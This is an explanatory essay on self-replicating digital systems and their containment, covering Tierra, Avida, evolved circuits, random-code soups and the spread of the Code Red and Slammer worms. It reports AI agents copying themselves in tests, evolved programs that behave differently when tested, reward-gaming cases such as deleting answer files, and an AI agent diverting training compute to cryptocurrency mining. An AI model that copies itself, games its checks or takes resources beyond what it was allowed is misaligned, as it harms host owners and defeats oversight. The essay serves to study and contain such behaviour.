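# Containing self-replicating software and machines, and the costs they impose on others

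## What self-replicating digital systems are and what it means to contain them

Self-replicating digital systems are programs and machines that make copies of themselves. They include computer worms, self-copying programs that some biologists breed to study evolution, and AI agents that have copied themselves to other computers in tests. Some of these systems change as they multiply and develop behavior that no designer wrote. All of them need equipment to run on, and it usually belongs to somebody, so the people who build or study these systems have had to think about how to keep them within limits.

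In 1991 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, described Tierra, a system in which he placed one program in a block of empty computer memory. The program copied itself, one instruction at a time, into a free part of the block. Both programs then did the same, and so on. Once the memory was full, the operating system began to delete older programs to make room for new ones (Taylor, 2014, *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*). Ray's program was 80 instructions long and the block held about 60,000 (*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*), enough for about 750 copies. A population that doubles every round would fill that space within ten rounds.

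Ray's program is a replicator, meaning anything that causes copies of itself to be made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word to generalise what evolutionary theory had said about genes. The program's host is the computer, network or environment whose resources it uses to run and copy itself. Writers on computer viruses often use "host" for the program a virus attaches itself to, but here it always means the machine or its surroundings.

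The computer scientist Eugene Spafford objected to calling such programs self-reproducing. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), he pointed out that the computer copies the virus, much as a factory, not the blueprint, builds a photocopier. He is right, and this is the reason for the loose wording "causes copies". It also means that defenders can focus on the host, since a replicator can do only what its host carries out. Spreading alone does not count as self-replication. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the example of red dye in water, whose colour spreads everywhere although nobody would say that the dye reproduces.

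### Resources, costs and limits

Ray treated processor time as the energy of his programs and memory as their material. A replicator that travels between computers also uses network capacity. The Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged networks as it multiplied on thousands of machines. Spafford argued that viruses used no extra electricity, because most computers drew the same power whether busy or idle. Some processors now save power when idle, so a replicator that keeps them busy adds to someone's electricity bill. Machines that built machines would also need metal, parts and room. Ray (1995), in *Living Together*, expected much more conflict with people over these resources than over the ones programs use, because such machines would share our physical space.

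Self-replicating software also takes up people's attention. When Spafford wrote, as many as several dozen new viruses a week were appearing for the MS-DOS operating system, and somebody had to keep updating the lists of known patterns that scanning software used to recognise them. Tools that looked for altered files instead raised false alarms, and users who saw too many stopped reading them.

Whether self-replicating software wrongs anyone depends on whose resources it uses. Tierra filled memory that Ray had set aside for it, so he bore the consequences of his own decision. When a worm fills a stranger's computer, the loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The user's consent also matters. Spafford observed that compilers and backup utilities meet some definitions of a virus, but their users know roughly what they do and have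 at least implicitly agreed to it. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby built self-spreading software, which he called liveware, that announces itself and asks permission before it acts. Viruses run without the user's knowledge or consent, and Spafford wrote that experience had shown that nobody can recall them. Even viruses that their authors meant to be benign did significant damage through bugs and unexpected interactions.

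Containment is any measure that limits where a replicator can run, how many copies exist or how long they last. Escape means that a replicator, or a variant of it, runs or reproduces outside the limits set for it. A program limited to a hundred copies has therefore escaped if there are a thousand, even if they are all on the permitted machine. Successful containment does not guarantee safety. Ray kept his programs on a virtual computer, one that exists only as software, so the real machine treated them only as data. He still advised restricting the peripheral devices that evolving programs could reach, because a program can do harm through whatever it controls without leaving the place where it is allowed to run.

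Every replicator eventually stops growing when its resource runs out, but a limit set in advance can stop it while some of the resource remains. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* reports simulations in which small neural networks update the cells of a grid. In one run with a fixed budget, cells died and came back, and the grid kept some empty space. In a run without a budget, the population stopped growing only when it had filled the grid and left no space for others. After that, few cells died and few new agents formed.

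### How a machine can copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. A machine that builds its own duplicate from a description seems to need a description that contains a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one description in two ways. *From Idea to Reality* describes his machine as having a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, along with an encoded description of all three. The copying unit duplicates the description without interpreting it, while the building unit follows it as instructions for making three new units. The control unit coordinates the other two and ensures that the new machine receives a copy of the description. The new machine then has everything it needs to repeat the process.

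This arrangement also explains how descendants inherit changes. The machine can include a further part, D, which does some other job and is also in the description. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* works through the effects of random errors in that description. An error in the passage for A, B or C produces a machine that cannot reproduce, so the line ends. An error in the passage for D produces a machine that still reproduces but does its other job differently. Because B copies the description as it stands, every descendant inherits the difference.

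### What evolution requires

Evolution by natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce, whose offspring resemble their parents, and whose members differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) groups these requirements into three conditions (heredity, variation and unequal success), with reproduction included in the last. It notes that Darwin's reasoning seems to apply to any system of entities that meets them.

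If one variant leaves *a* copies per round and another leaves *b*, the ratio of the first to the second is multiplied by *a/b* each round, and by (*a/b*)ⁿ over *n* rounds. In a population of a thousand, the descendants of a single mutant with a ten per cent advantage will match the rest in number after about 73 rounds and outnumber them by a thousand to one after another 73. The result holds even when memory is full, as long as both variants are equally likely to be deleted. This process, in which variants that leave more copies become more common, is called selection. It requires no intelligence or intent from the replicator or anyone else.

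Even the ability to copy can arise without a designer. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 524,288 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes in the machine language of the Z80 microprocessor. In every round, random changes altered some of the programs. The simulation then joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and split the resulting memory back into the two original places. The system had no command for reproduction, but programs that overwrote their partners with themselves appeared and spread until they dominated the grids. However, the simulation let any program write over its neighbour, which few real computers would allow.

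Meeting the conditions for evolution starts selection but does not determine how far it goes. Taylor's review of digital worlds found that they tend to produce a burst of novelty and then stall; each run of Tierra ended in a state where the only changes still occurring made no difference to success. There is also some dispute over whether evolution requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents simulations in which a population changes through its members' interactions with their environment, although none of them reproduces. Containment is mainly concerned with systems that can multiply onto new hosts, which such a population cannot do.

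In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems undergo a form of selection but denies that they must therefore become selfish or dangerous. He argues that the outcome depends on what the selection rewards and on who controls reproduction, which breeders of domestic animals control closely. This seems correct, since the arithmetic above shows that the variant with more copies wins but not what that variant will be like. But a replicator can be a nuisance without being clever or hostile. *Robot Evolution* makes the same point about evolving machines, which could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence if there were many of them and they worked together.

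### Three kinds of copying

Most worms copy themselves exactly. Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs independently and travels from machine to machine over a network, whereas a virus inserts itself into other programs. Some viruses alter their own code each time they copy themselves, typically by encrypting it with a new random key, which defeats scanners that look for a fixed pattern of bytes. Spafford did not count this as evolution, because the virus's behaviour stays the same. New behaviour came only from programmers, who edited existing viruses to get past the defences of the day. Exact copies can be very hard to eradicate, and Spafford expected the viruses of his time to circulate for many years even if nobody wrote another. But because the copies are identical, closing the hole through which one enters closes it to all of them until a person writes a new version.

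Digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete for computer time and memory, can evolve past the barriers meant to contain them, and so could robots that evolved. Copies differ at random, and when a barrier stops most variants, any that get past it can spread without competition from the rest. The barrier thus becomes one of the selection pressures. Ray foresaw that programs loose on a network might evolve ways around each attempt to remove them. He thought this highly unlikely, because almost any random change to a working program in an ordinary machine language breaks it. He had designed a special language for Tierra to get around that problem.

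Cicala and colleagues' experiment weakens the argument from brittleness somewhat, since the Z80 is a commercial processor and nobody designed its language with evolution in mind. The experiment also tested the effect of blocking a means of copying. The most successful programs relied on a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When the researchers removed that instruction and two close relatives, a different copier emerged, using a cruder method that had been available throughout, which was to move one byte at a time in a loop. It took over far more slowly, and without an added mathematical task that raised a program's chances of interacting, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds. These were 32-byte programs in an emulator, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly anything similar could happen on a working network.

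An AI agent that rewrites its successor would copy with deliberate modification. In Spafford's account, the programmer supplied every improvement to a virus, but such an agent could make the improvements itself. It may also adapt much faster than a program that changes by random mutation. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so Ray's 80-instruction program has 2,480 variants that differ in one instruction and about three million that differ in two. If getting past some barrier takes two particular changes, neither of which helps alone, random mutation has to produce one combination among those three million. An agent that can read the error message and work out what stopped it could make both changes in a single generation, even for a barrier that none of its ancestors had met.

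Each kind is therefore harder to contain than the one before if other things are equal, but often they are not. Spafford doubted that a virus capable of evolving could spread widely, because it would be orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected and too few machines could run it. An AI agent that has to carry a large model with it has a similar handicap. A worm of a few thousand bytes can find hosts nearly everywhere, and may do more damage in a day than a more capable replicator that needs a rack of specialised processors.

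### Capacity, tendency and success

The claim that a system "can replicate itself" conflates three things that need different evidence. Capacity is whether the system can produce a working copy when given the tools and asked to. Tendency is whether, and how often, it does so unasked. Success in the open world is whether the copies last and make further copies on hosts whose owners are trying to remove them. For a worm, capacity and tendency hardly differ, because it copies itself whenever it runs, but success is still a separate question. Of the thousands of viruses on record when Spafford wrote, only several hundred had established themselves, and he expected few of each week's new viruses to become widespread.

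An AI agent's tendency to copy itself, its capacity to do so, and its ability to survive determined opposition can vary independently. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who have warned that AI systems may soon evolve outside human control, cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting and others in which models broke into computers to copy themselves. The unprompted copying bears on tendency and the break-ins on capacity, but neither measures survival. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that the copying seen so far is not a consequence of evolution, though they think it opens the way to it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to test directly for evolution by checking whether the whole system around a model, and not only the model,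 has acquired replication, heredity, variation and selection.

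## How strategies arise that nobody programmed

Ray published all of Tierra's rules and the full code of the only program he put into it, which he called the ancestor. He had first written it to debug the simulator, and it only copies itself. Everything else that appeared in Tierra came from the rules and from chance.

### How Tierra works

The ancestor begins by measuring itself. Four do-nothing instructions in a fixed pattern mark its beginning, and four in another pattern mark its end. It finds both markers and subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80 instructions. It then requests a free block of 80 places in the shared memory and calls its copying routine, which copies the code across one instruction at a time. A final instruction turns the new block into an independent program, and the parent goes back to request another block. The first copy takes 839 steps. Later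 ones take 813, because the program does not measure itself again.

The markers mattered because they let one program run another's code. A jump in most machine languages gives a numerical address, but in Tierra it gives a pattern. The program then continues from the nearest place in memory where the complementary pattern occurs, even if that is inside another program. Ray stopped programs from writing to each other's memory but let them read and run each other's code.

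Each program has a simulated processor, and the operating system gives each processor a short slice of time in turn. If all slices are equal, short programs have the advantage because they need fewer slices to finish a copy. Ray could also make the slices grow with a program's length, which removed or reversed that advantage. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts to delete them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and generally rise as they age, and those that cause errors rise faster.

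Mutations come from three sources. The system flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor has a copying error. Finally, instructions occasionally execute incorrectly, so that a command to add one adds two or nothing.

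### Parasites, resistance and shorter programs

A single flipped bit in the ancestor's 42nd instruction turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, which leaves its offspring without a copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls the missing routine, the search for its marker continues into neighbouring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions, and often finds the routine of a full-length program. The short program's processor then runs the neighbour's code, which copies the short program.

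Ray called such programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Parasites read and ran a neighbour's code, which was permitted, but never altered it, so the write protection never failed. The only direct harm they did was to compete for space and time, but they competed well because they were short. When they became too numerous, most had no copying routine within reach. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the full-length programs recovered until the cycle began again.

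Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. Populations of these programs lasted for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Eventually a parasite of 51 instructions invaded. It descended in one step from the 45-instruction type, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. Ray tested fourteen other variants of the same length against the resistant programs, and none could invade.

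Other programs went beyond resisting parasites and took over their processors. One was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite's processor ran this program's code, the code overwrote the processor's record of what to copy, and from then on the processor copied the program instead of the parasite. Such programs drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, followed by programs of 27 instructions that sat between them and captured their processors. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

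When the rules favoured short programs, the ones that copied themselves unaided also shrank. The shortest Ray saw had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 steps. The ancestor needed 839, so the shorter program was 5.75 times as fast. Its shorter code accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and quicker copying for the remaining factor of 1.6. This shrinking took a few hours of real time. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions no matter how long they continued, so selection did not reliably find the best solution available.

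Changing one operating system setting, which controlled how slices of processor time were allotted, could make programs evolve to be longer instead of shorter. When the slices favoured neither short nor long programs, populations stayed near the ancestor's length for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions.

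At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop before checking whether it had finished, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. The program had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time. Ray mentions the doubling only in passing, but it matters for containment because the operating system rationed processor time.

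He also found that populations could keep evolving without the mutations he introduced. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, causing large-scale rearrangements. To stop evolution when parasites were present, he had to set the mutation rate to zero and require every program to produce exact copies.

### Programs that behaved differently in the test

Avida, a later system of the same kind as Tierra, gives programs more processor time if they perform certain computing tasks, so programs that do the tasks reproduce faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to hold reproduction rates steady so he could study how organisms withstand harmful mutations. Nobody was trying to prevent anything in Tierra, but Ofria was, and the programs evolved to get around his controls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues,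 2018) describes what happened.

Ofria had the system pause at every mutation, move the mutant into a separate test environment and measure how fast it reproduced. If it reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria had been supplying the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs and reproduced quickly the rest of the time.

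This behavior can arise without any program knowing that it is in a test, although it resembles deception and the account describes the programs as playing dead. Suppose a thousand mutations each make a program reproduce faster, and one of them also makes it halt on the inputs used in the test. The test deletes the programs with the other 999. The survivor then multiplies among slower programs, and after enough rounds nearly every program descends from it. Ofria's filter removed only the fast programs that were also fast during the test, so the fast programs that remained were those that slowed down or stopped when tested.

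He then varied the test inputs to match those of the normal environment, which helped but did not end the problem. Some programs now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test. The system tested a program only when a mutation occurred, so if a program passed by chance, its exact copies would have gone untested. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors, which left no separate test in which a program could behave differently.

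Lehman and colleagues tell the story in two paragraphs and don't say how many runs or programs were involved. A more systematic experiment by Cicala and colleagues gives it some support. They ran some of their simulations with a penalty on programs that took many steps to solve a mathematical task. In these runs, programs evolved that distinguished the test from an ordinary encounter with another program and ran less of their code during the test, the one situation where the penalty applied. They were not evading anything, since they still had to solve the task.

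### Circuits that used their surroundings

Tierra and Avida are examples of the ecosystem scenario, in which variants reproduce by themselves and the environment determines which persist. Engineers who use evolution usually work in the breeder scenario, in which people choose which variants to reproduce and then reproduce them. In practice, they write a formula that scores each candidate, and a computer copies the high scorers with small changes. This gives the designer much more control, but the results can still be very odd.

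*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment by Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, in which the candidates were settings for a reconfigurable chip. A computer can change the internal connections of such a chip by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of the chip with 100 logic cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He left out the clock or other timing component that a designer would normally include, although a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

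He started with fifty random strings. The computer loaded each one into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 strings of the next generation from high-scoring parents, changing an average of 2.7 bits in each. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than pass its input through to its output. By generation 3,500 it gave the right answer except for rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

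To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if performance did not suffer. Most cells proved unnecessary. But fixing some cells made the circuit worse even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. He concluded that they influenced their neighbours in some way other than through the normal wiring. The timing may have depended on stray capacitance, the small, unintended charge that conductors store, but nobody had established this. The score depended only on voltages on this one chip, so the process did not favour a circuit that obeyed the rules of digital design or would work on another chip.

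Paul Layzell ran a similar experiment with ten transistors joined by programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that designers use to build one. The target rate was 25,000 times a second. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that a score for oscillation alone gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

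Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within one per cent of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they picked up and amplified radio signals from personal computers in the laboratory, and those signals were stable enough over the two milliseconds of measurement. Copper tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. The output voltage of many of these circuits also rose when somebody brought a hand close to them.

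Other circuits depended on their surroundings in less dramatic ways. Some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to zero volts, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Others oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In a typical successful oscillator, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

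Partial credit seems to have been the weak point, but evolution by small steps needs a score that rises a little for a circuit that is slightly better than useless. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, all failed. But the more ways there are to earn a few points, the more likely it is that one of them leads away from the goal. Layzell's credit for amplitude got his experiment started, but a circuit could also earn it by amplifying somebody else's signal.

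Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced their radio. A simulation contains only the influences its author thought relevant, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room. Their point about radios is fair, but evolution can also exploit a simulation's errors. In Lehman and colleagues' collection, Karl Sims describes simulated creatures that he was evolving to swim. Some moved at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator calculated motion in time steps, and when parts moved fast, errors built up and gave the creatures free energy.

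### Copying from random code

Ray gave Tierra a working replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one would arise without that help. The researchers filled a simulated soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of these copy a byte from one place to another. The system paired programs at random, then joined, ran and split each pair, as in the later experiment by Cicala and colleagues. It had no score or goal, and apart from occasional mutations the programs changed only by running.

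Copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. If the first batch of random programs had contained the successful copiers, takeovers should have come early, but only three of 1,000 runs had one within 128 rounds. Switching off mutation did not make takeovers noticeably rarer either. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

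Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, cast doubt on that explanation in *BFF*. Compression detects a copier only once it has spread, and many copiers never do. When the 2024 team put one hand-written copier into the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. The 2026 team therefore built a detector for single programs. It runs a program against random bytes, runs the resulting copy against more random bytes, and so on for five generations, then checks whether enough of the code has survived. This let them compare the soup with drawing programs at random.

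| How the programs arose | Programs tested before the first copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random draws, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random draws, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a byte and the corresponding byte in its partner are 64 bytes apart. Based on these counts, Knierim and colleagues argue that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find copiers. That seems right, although the faster draws relied on facts about the language that the researchers knew beforehand, and the soup still did far better than the plain random draws. Copiers did need interaction to spread. When the team limited how copied fragments could combine, copiers still appeared but could no longer take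 over. Cotler and colleagues point out that John Koza had already found self-copying programs in Lisp by random search.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest copier they could write took 60 bytes. No copier arose spontaneously in billions of executions, nor in a modified version where 25 bytes were enough, although copiers they inserted by hand often took over quickly. In a language where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts which languages will produce replicators, but the length of the shortest possible copier looks important.

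Copiers can also displace the task-solving code that researchers want. In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, a program that solved its task was certain to get a chance to interact if no penalty applied, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Even so, the first copiers to dominate used all 32 of their bytes for copying, which left no room for other code. As they spread, the number of tasks solved fell. It recovered only when more compact copiers, which had space for other code, replaced them.

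### A case from AI training

Something similar may have happened in the training of a large AI model. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, an AI agent for programming that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated actions more likely. According to the report, the agent diverted some of the computing power provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The team noticed because a firewall flagged suspicious traffic, which they matched to the agent's actions in their training logs.

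The report does not describe the agent copying itself, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model instead of letting variants compete to reproduce, so this was not replication. The case resembles the evolved circuits in that an automatic process repeatedly favoured whatever scored well. The resemblance may be loose, because *Let It Flow*'s account of the incident does not identify any reward that mining would have increased. The paper calls the mining a side effect of letting the agent use tools while optimising it, but the agent might have picked up the behaviour from earlier training data. The account also relies on the developers' reading of their own logs.

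### What the designer leaves open

In nearly all of these cases, somebody specified a score or an environment with a particular result in mind, but only the specification affected what happened. A formula that rewards strong signals can score a radio as highly as an oscillator. Lehman and colleagues add that loopholes are often easier to reach than the intended solution. If so, a search that starts from random candidates and makes small changes will often reach the loophole first.

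Some of their examples come from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repair by the tests it passes. When GenProg was used to fix a sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and some programs evolved to sleep forever because sleeping did not count towards the limit. In a third, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave full marks to that program and its competitors.

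All of these problems could be fixed. Lehman and colleagues report that the GenProg researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions, much as Ofria eventually found a measurement that kept working. But in each case somebody had to notice the problem first, and neither Ofria nor Layzell could have done so from the scores alone. Ofria noticed because he was watching a rate that should have stayed level, and Layzell because he examined his circuits with an oscilloscope.

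It is hard to say how common such surprises are. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had little reason to submit runs that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. But this compares one kind of surprise with others and is little evidence of how often an ordinary run goes wrong. Such collections can show that an outcome is possible and help explain how it came about. Estimating how often it happens requires a count that includes the uneventful runs, such as Layzell's ten oscillators in twenty attempts, and few of these stories include one.

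## How fast replicators spread and when they die out

A population of replicators doubles each round if every replicator makes one copy of itself. One copy becomes 1,024 in ten rounds and just over a million in twenty. If each doubling takes *d* seconds, there are 2^(*t*/*d*) copies after *t* seconds. The formula has no upper limit, so it describes only the beginning of an outbreak, when free hosts are plentiful. A worm that has taken one vulnerable host in a thousand can look harmless, but it is only ten doublings away from taking nearly all of them.

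### The logistic equation

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, compared with several thousand for the Internet Worm of 1988. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and found its targets by trying Internet addresses at random. Each attempt is called a scan. The addresses were 32 bits long, so there were 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the worm's growth with the logistic equation:

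*dI/dt* = β*I*(1 − *I/N*)

Here *I* is the number of infected hosts, *N* is the number of vulnerable hosts, and *dI/dt* is the rate at which *I* grows. The rate β is the number of new hosts that one copy infects per hour while nearly all hosts are still uninfected. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable hosts that are uninfected. At first this share is close to 1, and the worm's population doubles every 0.69/β hours. Once half of the hosts are infected, half of the vulnerable machines that a copy finds already carry the worm, so each copy infects new hosts at half the original rate. New infections peak at this point, at β*N*/4 per hour, and then decline.

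Staniford and colleagues got a good fit to Code Red's traffic with β at 1.8 per hour. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, used 1.6 for their own measurements. With a β of 1.6 and 360,000 hosts, the equation predicts a peak of 2,400 new infections a minute. They measured a little over 2,000, although they lost some data around the peak. This is close agreement for an equation that ignores differences between machines and assumes nobody repairs them.

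Moore, Shannon and colleagues give a formula for β in *Internet Quarantine*. If each copy makes *r* random scans per second, then β = *rN*/2³² per second. A larger vulnerable population therefore gives the worm more hosts to infect and makes it spread faster. The formula applies only if copies search independently. An earlier version of Code Red spread slowly because it started its random number generator from the same value on every machine. Each new copy tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune. The version that infected 359,000 machines differed mainly in using a different starting value each time.

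### Slammer and the shortage of bandwidth

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It fitted into a single network packet of 404 bytes, which it sent without waiting for a reply, and it averaged about 4,000 scans a second. The Code Red worm managed about 11 a second because it had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could send itself.

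*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, plus or minus one second. The copies' combined scanning rate peaked at more than 55 million scans a second after about three minutes. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses, which they regarded as a minimum.

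The table compares this with rough predictions of how long one copy would take to reach 90 per cent of 75,000 hosts.

| Assumption | Time to reach 67,500 hosts |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 8.5 seconds, without limit | 2 min 16 s |
| Logistic growth, starting at the same rate | 2 min 45 s |
| The same, with at most 55 million scans a second in total | 4 min 43 s |
| Observed | Within 10 min |

The shortage of hosts adds only about half a minute, because it slows the worm noticeably only in the last few doublings. The shortage of bandwidth matters more. The worm would have had about 14,000 copies after two minutes, and at 4,000 scans a second each, they would have produced 55 million scans a second. From then on, each new copy could scan only by taking bandwidth from the others. If all 75,000 hosts had scanned at the early rate, the total would have been 300 million scans a second, more than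 five times the measured peak.

The remaining difference is hard to interpret. Ten minutes is an upper bound because the monitors could not time each infection. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) think that most of the hosts they counted were infected in the first few minutes. The calculation also leaves out the fact that some networks shut down under the load.

The doubling time may be slightly too long. The researchers equate it with a rate of seven new hosts per copy per minute, at which one copy takes about 8.6 seconds on average to find one host. The number of copies doubles sooner than that because new copies start searching at once. For the same rate, the logistic equation gives a doubling time of about six seconds. Unlimited doubling would then have taken only 95 seconds, so the limits would have had a larger effect.

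A worm that scans as fast as Slammer also puts less common software at risk. By the formula for β, such a worm with only 20,000 possible hosts would spread 3.75 times more slowly than Slammer, but it would still infect nearly all of them in under an hour.

### When a lineage dies out

The logistic equation assumes that copies last forever. In practice, owners clean their machines or switch them off, so whether a replicator spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed. While free hosts are plentiful, R equals β, the rate at which a copy finds new hosts, multiplied by the average time a copy survives. If copies find 1.8 hosts an hour and last ten hours on average, R is 18.

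The standard model is a branching process, in which each copy independently leaves a random number of successors, R on average, and then disappears. Starting from one copy, there are on average Rⁿ copies in generation *n*. When R is below 1, this average shrinks towards zero. The chance that any copy remains cannot exceed the average number remaining, so it also shrinks towards zero, and the lineage is certain to die out.

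When R is exactly 1, the average number of replicators stays at 1, but the actual number fluctuates and cannot recover once it reaches zero. Extinction is still certain, although it may take a long time. The one exception is a replicator that always leaves exactly one successor, since its numbers never fluctuate.

A lineage may also die out by chance when R is above 1. Suppose each copy leaves two successors with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so R is 1.2. Let *q* be the probability that the lineage of a single copy dies out. This happens if the copy leaves no successors, or if it leaves two and both of their lineages die out, so *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*². The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller is the correct one. Two out of three such lineages therefore die out, although the average number of copies grows by 20 per cent per generation. The hand-written copier that Agüera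 y Arcas and colleagues put into their soup of random programs usually failed to take over quickly, perhaps partly because of chance extinction.

Defenders can't rely on lineages dying out by chance if there are many escapes. If each lineage has a two-thirds chance of dying out, the probability that ten independent lineages all die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than two per cent.

Chance also affects how fast successful outbreaks spread, because a few lucky scans at the start make every later stage happen sooner. *Internet Quarantine* reports 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable hosts on average, but at least 80 per cent in the fastest few runs. A defence designed for the average outbreak would therefore regularly fail to contain faster ones.

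### Limiting the number of scans

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, used the extinction condition to calculate how many scans a network can allow each machine. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2³² addresses, a random scan has about a one in 11,930 chance of finding one. If each copy can make at most *M* scans, R is at most *M*/11,930, so a limit below 11,930 keeps R below 1 and guarantees that the worm dies out. For Slammer, with an estimated 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit is 35,791.

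An outbreak that is certain to end can still grow large first. Ten initial copies make 10R new copies on average, and those make 10R² more. The total, including the original ten, averages 10/(1 − R). The table shows this average for Code Red. It also shows the totals that Sellke and colleagues calculated the worm had a 95 per cent chance of staying within.

| Scans allowed per copy | R | Average total infected | 95 per cent of outbreaks stay within |
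|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | 150 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 |

At 11,500 scans the average would be 277, so a sensible limit is well below the threshold.

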